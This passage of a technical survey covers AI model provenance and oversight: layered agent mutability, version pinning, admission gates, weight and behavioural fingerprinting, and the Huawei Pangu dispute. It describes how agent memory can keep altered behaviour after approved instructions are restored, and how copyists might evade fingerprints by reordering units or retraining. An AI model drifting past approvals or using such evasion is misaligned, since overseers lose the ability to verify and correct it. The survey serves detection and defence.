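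Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, divides such an agent into five layers: the original training, later training to shape its behaviour, its written self-description, its memory, and any changes to its weights while in use. Some agents can edit the last three themselves. Tallam proposes a formula for how hard each layer is to oversee:

oversight load = (rate of change × effect on behaviour × difficulty of reversal) ÷ visibility

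(The published version adds a small constant to the visibility term to avoid dividing by zero.) Tallam scores the self-description at 0.02, because people can easily read it and restore an old copy, memory at 0.61 and weight changes at 0.90. These scores are based on Tallam's own illustrative estimates, not measurements, but it seems right that the part easiest to inspect is a poor guide to the rest.

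Tallam tested part of this on an agent running GPT-4.1 mini. Tallam replaced the agent's cautious self-description with one that favoured quick, decisive answers. The agent then stored memories from conversations in which users rewarded speed and confidence. A second model scored its answers to five workplace tasks, such as handling a suspicious payment. The score for the decisive style rose from 2.0 with the original self-description to 7.0 after the edit and the memories. When Tallam restored the original self-description but kept the memories, the score fell only to 5.4, so 3.4 points of the 5-point increase (68%) remained.

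Five tasks are too few to give much confidence in that number. The experiment also never ran the same conversations without the edited self-description, so the users' stated preferences might explain all of the remaining change. The cause may not matter much to someone relying on an approval, because the agent still behaved differently after the approved instructions were restored.

### Pinning versions and deciding when to re-approve

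Version pinning, which ties a system to one exact version of a model, protects against later edits to the model and reuse of its name. OWASP CycloneDX's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM* uses the repository's commit hash as the version, because models often lack the version numbers that software has. If a repository contains several quantised files, the guide treats each as a separate component. Chaudhuri and colleagues recommend giving every model and dataset a unique identifier and never changing a version after it is created.

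Pinning prevents silent replacement when users load the files themselves, but API customers depend on the provider to offer fixed versions and keep them unchanged. Pinning also stops improvements from arriving automatically, so someone has to watch for security fixes and decide when to move to a new version.

An organisation can pin most of an agent in the same way, by recording hashes of its weights, adapters, instructions, tool list and permissions. A change to any of these would then trigger a new approval. This won't work for memory, which may change in every conversation. Tallam argues that the frequency of review should depend on the deepest layer that is changing, not on the layer that is easiest to read. For an agent with memory, that probably means regularly saving copies of the memory and repeating a fixed set of behavioural tests. The copies also let the organisation undo a change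 properly. In Tallam's experiment, clearing the memory as well as restoring the self-description would have recreated the original setup exactly.

### Refusing undocumented models

Re-approval rules only help if something stops an unapproved model from running. *AI-BOM at Admission* (Mikhalev, 2026) describes a working check for Kubernetes, which runs applications across a group of machines. The system loads a model only if the request identifies it by hash, the operator has signed it, and it comes with a signed bill of materials that declares an Apache 2.0 or MIT licence. Mikhalev regularly tests the check with seven cases, one that should pass and six that should fail. The system refuses a correctly signed model whose bill declares GPL version 3, and another that has no bill.

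The published rules check a model's licence but not its ancestors. A similar rule could require the bill to list a parent, but it would have to accept base models, which have none. The simplest solution might be to require a signed statement that the developer trained such a model from scratch, so that an empty field always fails. The publisher could still lie. An honest publisher might also leave out a parent, because in Mikhalev's system the same operator signs both the model and its bill, and an operator who doesn't know about an undeclared parent will sign an incomplete bill.

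Strict rules would also exclude most public models, because few name their training data. Tan and colleagues therefore propose a gate with three outcomes: allow, quarantine and block. In their example, a team downloads a model that has no signing identity and uses a file format that can run code while loading. The gate scans the files, quarantines the model and lists what is missing. The team can ask for a safer format or a signature. If a trial run in isolation shows suspicious behaviour, such as unexpected network connections, the gate blocks the model. The proposal is a position paper, and Tan and colleagues have not yet measured how often the gate would stop harmless models or how much work the quarantine would create.

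Chaudhuri and colleagues suggest applying automatic rules to the inputs of training, much as Google already blocks unauthorised software from its production machines. A developer would then learn that a dataset or parent model is unacceptable before paying for the training run.

### What a country label leaves out

Some organisations and governments screen models by the publisher's country instead of by lineage. In the August 2026 study by Cisco and VAIL, Chang and colleagues argue that country is a poor substitute for lineage because models often inherit weights, data and other components across borders. They call this inheritance "provenance entanglement".

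The publisher of AceReason-Nemotron-7B, one of the models in their study, is NVIDIA, an American company. According to the model's documentation, NVIDIA made it by further training DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which DeepSeek had built on Alibaba's Qwen. A buyer who records only the publisher would list an American model, although DeepSeek and Alibaba are both Chinese. In VAIL's behavioural comparison, 27 of the 46 Nemotron models had documented Qwen base weights.

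Cisco's comparison of weights broadly agreed with VAIL's results. For the 22 Nemotron models in its catalogue with Qwen base weights, Qwen models made up 20.9% of the 15 nearest neighbours, against 12.0% expected by chance. Across all 37 Nemotron models the share was 15.3%, which could be due to chance (the 95% confidence interval for the ratio to the expected share runs from 0.99 to 1.56). Google's and Meta's models, which have no documented Qwen ancestry, showed no excess of Qwen neighbours. The study is good evidence that ancestry can remain detectable after a new publisher retrains and renames a model. It doesn't show that the Nemotron models inherited any flaw or that Alibaba has any control over them.

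A country label can also exaggerate a risk. If a company runs a downloaded Qwen model on its own servers, Alibaba doesn't receive the company's data and can't switch the model off. A buyer worried about data exposure or remote shutdown needs to know who hosts and updates the model, while one worried about an inherited backdoor needs the model's lineage and security test results. The publisher's country is the right thing to check when the country itself is the criterion, as it can be under sanctions.

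Cisco wants vendors to disclose their base models, derivation methods, major datasets, teacher models and licences, and who can still access or update a model after release. Its own study depended on NVIDIA's disclosures, but a publisher trying to get around a ban on Chinese models would have an obvious reason to omit this information.

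## Comparing weights to find undeclared copies

When a publisher leaves a parent out of a model's record, the weights usually still show the connection. Training starts from random weights, and the final weights depend heavily on them, so two laboratories that train the same design on the same text end up with almost unrelated weights. Fine-tuning, by contrast, changes the weights only a little. *SeedPrints* found that the random starting weights also give an untrained model slight biases in its predictions, and that these biases were still detectable after training.

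The simplest way to measure this is cosine similarity. A tester writes out each model's weights as one long list, multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. Dividing by the lengths of the two lists (each the square root of its sum of squares) gives a number between −1 and 1:

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) ÷ (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

Two lists of weights that point in the same direction have a cosine of 1. For independently trained models, the products of corresponding weights are negative about as often as they are positive, so they nearly cancel out. With 7 billion weights, chance would typically give a cosine of about 0.00001.

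*HuRef* (Zeng, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) compared Meta's LLaMA-7B with ten models built on it and four models with the same architecture that were trained from scratch. The ten derivatives scored between 0.996 and 0.9998, even though some had been pretrained further in Chinese. The four independent models scored between 0.010 and 0.015. These last scores are higher than chance would give, probably because some weights, such as those in normalisation layers, tend to be positive in every model.

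The resemblance also seems hard to train away. Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B while deliberately pushing its weights away from their original direction. When the cosine had fallen to 0.97, the average benchmark score was 40.3, compared with 62.5 after normal fine-tuning. At 0.87 the score was 33.4, about what guessing would achieve. They tested only one way of pushing the weights, and a copyist with a much larger training budget might do less damage.

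### Different weights, same function

A cosine near zero doesn't prove that two models are independent, because different weights can produce exactly the same answers. For example, suppose a tiny network has one input, x, and two hidden units. Each unit multiplies x by its input weight, replaces a negative result with zero, and multiplies that by its output weight. The network's answer is the sum of the two units' outputs.

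| Version | Input weights | Output weights | Answer for x = 1 | Answer for x = −1 | Cosine with original | Sum of input × output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3, −2 | 1, 6 | 3 | 12 | 1 | −9 |
| Units swapped | −2, 3 | 6, 1 | 3 | 12 | 0 | −9 |
| First unit rescaled | 30, −2 | 0.1, 6 | 3 | 12 | 0.60 | −9 |

Swapping the two units does not change the function, but it moves every weight, so the cosine falls to zero. Multiplying one unit's input weight by 10 and dividing its output weight by 10 also preserves the function, but the cosine falls to 0.60. A tester who looked only at the cosine could miss both copies.

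The last column suggests a solution. If the tester multiplies each unit's input weight by its output weight and adds the results, all three versions give −9. Zeng and colleagues apply this idea to the transformer, the architecture behind most language models. They identify three kinds of rearrangement: reordering hidden units, reordering the dimensions that represent each token, and changing pairs of attention matrices in ways that cancel out. They then multiply certain matrices together so that these rearrangements cancel. The products also include the embeddings (lists of numbers that represent tokens) of 4,096 rare tokens, which later training is unlikely to change much.

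On the same LLaMA models, the cosine similarities of these invariant quantities were 0.91 to 0.9995 for derivatives and at most 0.03 for independent models. The gap is slightly narrower than with raw weights, but still very wide. Zeng and colleagues also convert the quantities into an image of a dog, which looks similar for related models. A publisher can release this image as a fingerprint without releasing the weights.

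*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes rearrangements that preserve a model's architecture and output but that the method of Zeng and colleagues misses. Zeng and colleagues had believed that they covered them all. Newer methods are meant to be more general. Wang, Ma and colleagues summarise products of attention matrices by their singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches its inputs in different directions. Zeng (2026), in *AWM*, matches the corresponding parts of two models, then compares them. This method classified all 60 related pairs and 90 unrelated pairs correctly, in under 30 seconds on a consumer graphics card. That result doesn't rule out a false positive rate of 1%, because a test with that rate would have about a 40% chance of making no mistakes on 90 unrelated pairs.

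### Comparing internal representations

A tester can also compare the internal states of two models as they run. A method called REEF feeds both models the same 200 prompts and records each model's internal state at a chosen layer. For each model, it calculates how similar the internal states are for every pair of prompts, which gives a 200-by-200 table. It then measures how similar the two tables are with a score called centred kernel alignment (CKA). Reordering a model's units doesn't change its table, and the comparison works even if the two models' layers have different widths.

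REEF is good at picking the closest relative from a short list. In *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026), both REEF and HuRef identified the correct base for all 48 derivatives of six model families. Deciding whether a suspect descends from any of the candidates is much harder, because that requires a score that unrelated models rarely reach.

*From Representations to Computational Trajectories* tested this with the base and instruction-tuned versions of seven models. Related pairs averaged 0.843 and unrelated pairs averaged 0.718. Every unrelated pair scored above 0.5, the level below which REEF treats models as unrelated. This is partly because CKA gives high scores to almost anything when each prompt produces thousands of numbers and there are only 200 prompts. Two sets of random numbers scored 0.976. *Network of Theseus (like the ship)* (2025) found the same problem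 when untrained parts of GPT-2 Small scored 0.98 against trained parts of GPT-2 Large.

A corrected version of CKA reduced the score for random numbers to 0.001, but unrelated models still averaged 0.646, compared with 0.801 for related ones. Qwen3-1.7B's base version scored higher with Qwen2.5-7B (0.685) than with its own instruction-tuned version (0.674). The remaining similarity between unrelated models seems to come largely from training, apparently because models that learn from similar text come to organise it in similar ways. In a separate comparison, seven unrelated models had an average corrected score of 0.69 with their trained weights but only 0.46 with random ones.

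*TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) found the same effect with a different measure. They recorded which words ranked highest in a model's late layers for 250 prompts, then measured the overlap between models. Models that shared training data but no weights had an average overlap of 0.48, compared with 0.39 for fine-tunes and their bases. There were only three pairs in each group, so the order could easily change with more data, but the result is still a good reason not to treat similar representations as proof of copying.

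*From Representations to Computational Trajectories* proposes comparing how a model's internal state changes from layer to layer, on the theory that models can reach similar states by different routes. In the paper's experiments, the method separated related from unrelated models better than several existing methods, and it tolerated pruning, merging and reordering. Other researchers will need to test it on models they choose themselves.

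### A test that gives a p-value

Zhu and colleagues use the symmetry of hidden units to test whether two models are related. Their null hypothesis is that the models started from independent random weights. If so, unit 5 in one model is no more likely to resemble unit 5 in the other than unit 900. If one model is a fine-tune of the other, it has probably inherited the order of the units, so unit 5 in one will match unit 5 in the other.

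The tester measures how similar the two models are, then randomly shuffles the hidden units of one model and measures again. Suppose the original order gives a closer match than any of 99 shuffles. Under the null hypothesis that the models were trained independently, each of the 100 orders was equally likely to give the closest match, so the p-value is 1 in 100. This requires the training process to treat all hidden units alike, as standard methods do. Only one of the two models has to meet that condition, so a developer whose own model meets it can test a suspect model without trusting its makers' account of how it was trained.

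Getting a very small p-value this way would take an impractical number of shuffles. Zhu and colleagues therefore also use a faster version, which pairs each unit in one model with a similar unit in the other, checks whether the pairs follow the original order, and combines the results from all the layers. They tested 21 models with the Llama-7B architecture, which make 210 pairs, and correctly identified all 69 related pairs. For Llama 2 and four of its derivatives, the p-values were too small for the software to represent (below about 10⁻³⁰⁷). One of the four was Llemma, a mathematics model whose developers had trained it on a further 750 billion tokens, more than a third of what Meta used for Llama 2. The test also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, derives from Llama 2-70B.

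To check for false positives, Zhu and colleagues trained two models with the same design and data but different random starting weights and data order. Across four tests at four stages of training, the p-values ranged from 0.027 to 0.93. Only one of the 16 values was below 0.05, which is about what chance would produce. This is better evidence than most fingerprinting papers offer, because the two models were as similar as independent models are likely to be.

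However, the basic test will probably miss a copy if the copyist reorders the hidden units, so Zhu and colleagues have a second version for this case. In many current models, each hidden unit has two sets of incoming weights, and as far as they know, nobody can reorder the two sets differently without changing the model's function. The tester matches the units of the two models using the first set, then again using the second. If the models are related, the two matchings should agree, whatever order the units are in.

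This version has no mathematical guarantee, but on the 141 independent pairs its results were distributed roughly as p-values should be. It still detected the relationship after Zhu and colleagues replaced individual layers of a Llama 2 derivative with newly trained ones. It can also compare models of different sizes. For example, Meta made Llama 3.2-3B by pruning Llama 3.1-8B, and the test identified which layers of the larger model the smaller one's layers had probably come from.

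The null hypothesis is that the two models started from independent random weights, which doesn't rule out every kind of copying. A distilled student that started from fresh random weights counts as independent of its teacher under this test, whereas Cisco would class it as a descendant. Cisco classes two separate training runs from the same random seed as independent, but this test doesn't. A tiny p-value also doesn't show which model came first, or whether both descend from a third.

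### Cisco's Model Provenance Kit

The most accessible tool for these comparisons is probably Cisco's Model Provenance Kit, released in April 2026. It can compare two models directly or scan one model against a database of about 150 base models. It first compares the models' configuration files, which takes milliseconds. If the result is inconclusive, it then compares the weights using five signals.

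| Signal | What it compares |
|---|---|
| Embedding anchor similarity | How selected tokens' embeddings relate to one another |
| Embedding norm distribution | The lengths of the embeddings, which partly reflect how common each word is |
| Norm layer fingerprint | The weights of the normalisation layers, which fine-tuning barely changes |
| Layer energy profile | The overall size of the weights in each layer |
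| Weight-value cosine | The weights themselves, in a sample of layers |

The tool combines these into a weighted average between 0 and 1. It also compares tokenizers but leaves them out of the decision, because unrelated models often share one. StableLM and Pythia, for example, use the same tokenizer but have no common ancestor.

Cisco tested the tool on 55 related and 56 unrelated pairs. With a threshold of 0.70, it misclassified 4 of the 111. Cisco attributes all four errors to extreme restructuring, such as distilling a 12-layer model into 4 layers half as wide, or rebuilding a model's whole vocabulary for a specialised field. Help Net Security reports an F1 score (which combines missed and false matches) of 0.963. Four errors produce that score only if the tool missed three related pairs and matched one unrelated pair.

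Cisco built the benchmark itself, and these numbers may well be optimistic. According to its documentation, Cisco set the relative importance of the five signals using a 111-pair benchmark. If this is the same benchmark, as seems likely, the results partly measure how well Cisco fitted the tool to those pairs. Cisco's list of difficult cases also doesn't mention deliberately rearranged weights. Reordering hidden units should have little effect on the first four signals, but a published test would be more convincing.

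The first stage is harder to defend. Cisco claims in its announcement that two models with identical architecture specifications "can be confidently classified as related". When the tool finds a structural match, it returns the verdict "Confirmed Match" and replaces the score from the weights with the score from the configuration files. Yet Cisco also says in the announcement that a configuration file can't show whether someone copied the weights or trained them independently. The evidence supports the second statement. The four independent models in the LLaMA comparison had the same architecture as LLaMA-7B but almost unrelated weights, and Zhu and colleagues' matched pair had the same architecture by design.

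Cisco reports that the tool correctly separates Open LLaMA from Llama-2, so small differences in the configuration files may often prevent this mistake, but they can't when someone reproduces a published design exactly. An identical architecture is a good reason to compare the weights, but it can't replace that comparison. Cisco seems to have taken this approach in its Nemotron study, where Chang and colleagues used only the weight-based score. Anyone using the tool to support an accusation should also use only that score.

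### Reconstructing a family tree

With enough related models, a tester can try to recover the whole family tree. Suppose the straight-line distance between the weights of B and F in the earlier example is 3, between B and G is 4, and between F and G is 5. These proportions are plausible because two unrelated fine-tunes should change the weights in nearly perpendicular directions, so the three models form a nearly right-angled triangle. The shortest set of links connecting all three is B–F and B–G, which is the correct tree.

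Distances are the same in both directions, though, so they don't show which model came first. The same distances would fit equally well if F were the original, B a fine-tune of F, and G a fine-tune of B. Model Tree Heritage Recovery, a method developed by Horwitz and colleagues (2025), also uses the number of extreme values in the weights. Specialised fine-tuning tends to reduce this number, so the model with more extreme values is more likely to be the parent. An algorithm then searches for the tree that best fits both the distances and the directions. Broad pretraining tends to increase the number of extreme values, so a tester who misjudges which kind of training took place could get the direction backwards. A public log showing that B existed before F is much better evidence.

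Merged models don't fit into a tree, because each has more than one parent. M is the average of F and G, so it lies halfway between them. Because B, F and G form a right-angled triangle, M is 2.5 from all three, and distance alone can't distinguish its parents from its grandparent, B. A tester who has all four files can subtract B's weights from the others and see that the changes in M are half of F's changes plus half of G's. If G was never published, the tester can still find half of F's changes in M, but can't identify the source of the rest.

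*Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a more general procedure for finding multiple ancestors. It finds the candidate most similar to the suspect, tests whether it is closer than chance would explain, removes it from the pool and repeats until no remaining candidate passes the test. With two true ancestors among 50 candidates, the procedure found both in 96% of cases and returned 2.1 models on average. These experiments compared the models' answers instead of their weights. The ancestors were parents and grandparents in a chain, so the results don't show how well the procedure handles merges, although it allows for them.

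Picking out the exact parent among close relatives is also difficult. Wu and colleagues tried to find the base models of five DeepSeek-R1 distillations. The correct base was among the top two candidates every time, but came first only once. In two cases, the top candidate was an instruction-tuned version of the correct base, which makes it a sibling of the distilled model.

### The dispute over Huawei's Pangu model

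In July 2025 a group called HonestAGI used a weight comparison to accuse Huawei of copying. Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025) argued in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* that Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE was derived from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Pangu is a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many sub-networks and uses only some of them for each token. The alleged method was "upcycling", which means copying parts of a finished model into the sub-networks and continuing to train.

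For each layer, HonestAGI calculated the standard deviation of the weights in each of four attention matrices, which gave four curves running from the first layer to the last. It then put the curves on a common scale and measured how closely the curves of two models correlated. Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B had an average correlation of 0.927, while most pairs among the 12 models compared fell between 0.3 and 0.7. Zhang (2025) reports that HonestAGI also pointed to a copyright notice from the Qwen team in Huawei's published code.

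Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the accusation the next day, saying that the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", as quoted in The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen* (2025). According to The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims*, Huawei acknowledged using open-source code and said it had licensed and marked all of it properly. The original analysis has since disappeared from GitHub.

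The main criticism of the statistic is that it also matches unrelated models, and Yoon and colleagues' own results partly support this. Independent models have a weight cosine of about 0.01, but even ordinary pairs often score above 0.5 on this statistic. Each curve reduces millions of weights per layer to a single number, so two models whose weights become gradually more spread out with depth will correlate whatever their origins. Some pairs within the Qwen family reached 0.9, which Yoon and colleagues attribute to shared training methods and infrastructure. If shared methods can produce 0.9, a score of 0.927 is suspicious but well short of proof. Several known derivatives did closely match their parents, which suggests that the statistic rarely misses related models. But this doesn't show how often unrelated models match, and 12 models are too few to find out.

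The copyright notice is evidence that Huawei reused Qwen's code, which Huawei doesn't really dispute, but a company can reuse code without reusing weights. Both models' weights were public, so a test that matches individual hidden units, such as the second version of Zhu and colleagues' test, could provide much stronger evidence either way. A match would be very hard to explain innocently, but a failure to match would be less conclusive because Huawei reports training Pangu on 13 trillion tokens, about 17 times as many as Llemma's developers added to Llama 2.

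## Testing a hosted model's lineage through its answers

Comparing weights requires both sets of weights, but the laboratory that made B has only black-box access to Q, the model behind the hosting company's API. It also can't see any hidden instructions the company adds to each prompt, or the settings that control how randomly Q picks its words. An owner can prepare by planting secret queries in a model before release, and a cooperative host could use secure hardware to prove which model it serves. Several tests need neither, so they also work on models already public.

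### Counting agreements

The simplest test counts how often two models continue a prompt in the same way. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) uses short random prompts whose next token is hard to guess. A prompt like "To be or not to" is useless because almost every model continues it with "be". The test compares only the first token of each answer and calculates the share of prompts on which the suspect and the base model match.

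This share means little alone, because unrelated models also agree fairly often. The tester therefore measures how often the suspect agrees with several control models known not to be its ancestors. Suppose Q matches B on 520 of 1,000 prompts and the closest control on 450. A standard test for comparing two proportions gives a p-value of about 0.001. With the same percentages but only 100 prompts, the p-value would be about 0.16, which is very weak evidence. The tester repeats the test for every control, using a stricter threshold to account for the number of comparisons, and reports a match only if Q agrees with B significantly more often than with any of them.

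Nikolić and colleagues tried this on more than 600 models from Hugging Face, with up to 4 billion parameters. With 3,000 prompts per model and no suspected parent specified, 90–95% of the parents that the test reported were correct (precision), and it found 80–90% of the true parents (recall). When they named a single suspected parent, precision was close to 100%.

On the benchmark of smaller models, increasing the number of prompts from 500 to 2,000 raised recall from 56% to 77% but lowered precision from 95% to 92%. Precision fell because the test checks whether Q agrees with B more than with the controls, which can happen even if Q isn't descended from B. With enough prompts, even a slight resemblance from similar training data becomes statistically significant.

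The choice of controls matters even more. With four controls picked at random, precision fell to 55% on a benchmark of general-purpose models and below 10% on a more varied one. Two unrelated medical models will probably give answers closer to each other's than to a general chatbot's, so testing a suspect medical model requires other medical models as controls. Nikolić and colleagues also assumed that the host isn't trying to evade the test.

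### Using the order of the training data

Kuditipudi and colleagues look for signs of the order in which B's training run used its examples. Models memorise some of their training text, and later examples partly overwrite the traces of earlier ones. A model derived from B should therefore assign slightly higher probabilities to B's late training examples than to its early ones. An unrelated model should show no such pattern, even if it was trained on exactly the same text, because it processed that text in a different order.

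To run the test, the laboratory draws a random sample of passages from its training record and notes when each one appeared. It then obtains each passage's log-likelihood under the suspect model (the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the passage). It ranks the passages by training position and again by log-likelihood, and calculates Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6(d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ²) ÷ (n(n² − 1))

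Here n is the number of passages and each d is the difference between a passage's two ranks. The result is 1 if the two rankings are identical, −1 if they are opposite, and close to 0 if they are unrelated.

Some passages are much easier than others for any model to predict, which can hide the effect of memorisation. The laboratory can correct for this by subtracting each passage's log-likelihood under an independent reference model. The table gives an invented example with five passages, using average log-likelihoods per token.

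| Position in training | Suspect | Reference | Difference | Rank of difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.10 | −2.11 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 2 | −3.40 | −3.44 | 0.04 | 3 |
| 3 | −1.75 | −1.78 | 0.03 | 2 |
| 4 | −2.95 | −3.00 | 0.05 | 4 |
| 5 | −2.62 | −2.70 | 0.08 | 5 |

The suspect's raw log-likelihoods show no pattern (ρ = −0.1). After the correction, only passages 2 and 3 are out of order. The squared rank differences add up to 2, so ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9.

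Five passages have 120 possible orders. One gives a correlation of 1, and the four that swap two neighbouring passages give 0.9. If the laboratory shuffled its data before training and the suspect has no connection to B, all 120 orders were equally likely, so the chance of a correlation of 0.9 or more is 5 in 120, a p-value of 0.042. This p-value is exact, whatever the data contained, however the suspect was built, and however much unrelated models usually resemble each other. The random shuffle serves the same purpose here as the control models do in the agreement test.

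A standard formula gives the p-value directly, because listing every order of 100,000 passages is infeasible. The test needs large samples because the real correlations are tiny, usually between 0.001 and 0.1. A correlation of 0.02 has a p-value of about 0.26 with 1,000 passages and about 10⁻¹⁰ with 100,000.

A controlled experiment helps explain why the signal is weak but persistent. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) repeated a training stage of the open model OLMo 2 1B, using coin flips to decide which documents to insert. Training on a document once raised the likelihood the model assigned to it on average, but rarely by enough to show that the model had been trained on it. After the full official post-training, 89% of the average effect remained.

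The order test also shows the direction of descent, which a comparison of weights usually can't. Suppose the laboratory had secretly built B from one of the hosting company's older models. The company would have finished that model before the laboratory shuffled B's data, so the older model's likelihoods couldn't reflect the shuffle.

### Results for Pythia and OLMo

Kuditipudi and colleagues tested 41 derivatives of Pythia and OLMo, two open model families whose training data order is available. The derivatives ranged from 1 billion to 12 billion parameters and included fine-tuned, preference-trained and weight-averaged models. The researchers report a p-value of at most about 10⁻⁸ for all but six, although their detailed results seem to show seven exceptions.

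Three of the exceptions were clear misses, with p-values from 0.03 to 0.64. All three were derived from 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia models and had become much worse than their base models at predicting the original training text. Kuditipudi and colleagues conclude that these models go undetected only with a significant loss of quality. That may be too optimistic, because one of the three appears from its name to be a finance model, which could get worse at predicting general text while getting better at financial tasks.

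Larger models retained the order better. The test linked a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia checkpoint to the same model after twice as much training, with a p-value of about 10⁻⁶⁶. Six models unrelated to the tested Pythia runs all had p-values above 0.1, as expected.

The test also exposed a public model that had apparently been mislabelled. EleutherAI trained Pythia models on two versions of a dataset called the Pile, one with duplicate documents removed. According to its documentation, pythia-2.8b-deduped was trained on the version without duplicates. However, its likelihoods showed no correlation with the order of that data, but did correlate with the order of the ordinary version, with a p-value of about 10⁻⁶⁰.

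### What the order test needs

Usually only the developer has a record of the order in which a model saw its training data, and publishing it could invite copyright claims or help competitors. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest disclosing part of it, such as the relative order of Wikipedia articles. An outsider would also need to know that the record is genuine, because a dishonest developer could query the suspect model first and then invent an order to fit its answers. The developer could rule this out by publishing a hash of the order in a public log before the suspect model exists.

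The strength of the evidence also depends on the reference model. When Kuditipudi and colleagues tested one Pythia model on 20 million tokens of its own training data, the p-value was about 10⁻¹⁹ with a reference model trained on almost the same data in a different order. It was 0.008 with Meta's Llama 3 8B as the reference and 0.21 with no reference. Most laboratories probably don't have a reference model that similar to their main model, so they may need far more queries than the Pythia results imply.

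Finally, the test needs token probabilities, which many commercial APIs don't provide. According to the API documentation cited in *Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026), Anthropic's interface and GPT-5 provide none, while OpenAI's chat completions interface and Google's Gemini can return them for the 20 most likely tokens. A tester can instead estimate the probabilities by sending the start of a passage and checking whether the answer continues with the correct token. With 3 million passages, this gave a p-value for OLMo-7B of 0.00016 with one query per passage and about 6 × 10⁻⁷ with four. However, OLMo-7B is a base model that continues text, and a hosted chatbot might reply to the fragment instead.

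Kuditipudi and colleagues estimate that a typical test would cost $179 at the May 2025 price of GPT-4.1 mini. The number of requests is a much bigger obstacle than the cost. The estimate assumes seven queries for each of 8 million passages, or 56 million requests, and a host could well notice and block that many.

### When only text is available

The reader of T can't query anything. Kuditipudi and colleagues offer two versions of the order test for this situation, and both still require B's training record.

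One version counts how many short phrases in the text also occur in each batch of training data, then checks whether the matches tend to come from later batches. It involves no retraining, but Kuditipudi and colleagues say it needs several hundred thousand tokens of text, and their main experiment suggests it needs more. Even for an unmodified model, the median p-value was 0.30 with 640,000 tokens and 0.025 with 1.28 million. The test might help a laboratory estimate how much of the text on a social network comes from its model, but a single paragraph is too short to test.

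In the other version, the laboratory repeats the last part of B's training several times, with the data in a new random order each time. It then checks whether the text is more probable under the real B than under these retrained models. For a tiny model with 3 million parameters, repeating the last 2% of training gave p-values below 0.001 from only 320 tokens.

The evidence for larger models is weaker. OLMo 2's developers had already trained three versions of its final stage on different shuffles, so Kuditipudi and colleagues used those as the copies. With 640 tokens from the 7-billion-parameter model, the median approximate p-value was 0.0014, but a quarter of the trials gave 0.06 or more. In the experiments with tiny models, the test also lost power once the researchers had fine-tuned the suspect on 1% as many documents as the original training run used. T comes from a quantised merge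 of two fine-tunes, so one paragraph is unlikely to be enough.

### Tests without a training record

*STEMMA* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) looks for shared mistakes, much as scholars trace the ancestry of manuscripts through inherited copying errors. It uses multiple-choice questions, which a model's answers divide into a few "decision regions", one for each option. A derivative should inherit most of these regions from its parent, even if it words its answers differently.

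The tester starts with 3,000 questions from MMLU, a standard exam-style benchmark, and selects 40 that the base model gets wrong. For each one, the base model must choose the same wrong option by a clear margin whatever order the options are in, and an unrelated model must rarely choose it. The tester then asks the suspect model the 40 questions in four different orders and counts how many of the 160 answers match the base model's. In one example where each model answered 40 questions once, a related model matched the base model on 39 and an unrelated one on 10. With randomly chosen questions, the counts were 32 and 21.

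In tests by Zhang and colleagues on 770 pairs drawn from 56 public models, Stemma detected 87.8% of related pairs at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of unrelated ones. Its AUC, the probability that a related pair scores higher than an unrelated one, was 0.967. The agreement test of Nikolić and colleagues scored 0.556, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance. Much of this gap seems to come from prompt formatting, because some models received plain text and others a chat format. When every model received plain text, the agreement test scored 0.988 and Stemma 0.965. Stemma is still the better choice for most hosted models, since the host usually controls the format.

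Stemma offers no formal guarantee about false positives. The 1% rate represents about seven mistakes among 672 unrelated pairs, and another collection of models could produce a higher rate. Zhang and colleagues didn't test a host that tries to evade detection, for example by training Q to answer MMLU questions differently. They advise against basing enforcement on a Stemma score alone.

Published error rates may not carry over to new conditions. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that optimises strings of text to make a base model slightly favour one chosen word over another, then checks whether a suspect model has the same preferences. The paper reports high detection rates and almost no false positives on about 700 variants of five base models. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, the same method had an AUC of 0.516, which is close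 to chance. The two studies used different models and settings, so both results could be correct.

If an API returns the most likely tokens, a tester can use TokenPrint, the word-overlap method that Wu and colleagues tried on five DeepSeek distillations. They calibrate the overlap score by subtracting the overlap between answers to different prompts, which reflects common words and shared tokenizers. They then compare the result with scores for pairs of models whose relationship is documented. Using only the top five output tokens, TokenPrint separated models of the same lineage group from others with an AUC of 0.87.

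Even so, the scores for different relationships overlap. Wu and colleagues offer them as reference ranges and don't guarantee an error rate for any one pair. TokenPrint also always returns a nearest candidate, even when the true parent isn't on the list. When Wu and colleagues removed the true base of each of the five distillations from the list, the top candidate was always a relative from the same developer.

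Model Provenance Set, Qiu and colleagues' procedure for seeking several ancestors, has a formal guarantee. With enough prompts, the list it returns should include every true ancestor with at least a chosen probability, such as 95%. However, the proof defines true ancestors as the candidates whose answers are closest to the suspect's, so it assumes the link between resemblance and descent that a tester wants to establish. The definition also suits grandparents poorly, because Qiu and colleagues found that similarity declines with each generation.

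The guarantee covers missed ancestors but doesn't limit how many unrelated models are listed. That is reasonable for screening, when someone will investigate each listed model further. Qiu and colleagues also propose using a high p-value as a "Non-Infringement Score", which seems risky. A high value means only that no candidate stood out, which could also happen if the true parent wasn't among the candidates or the copyist had altered the model heavily.

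### Unrelated models that behave alike

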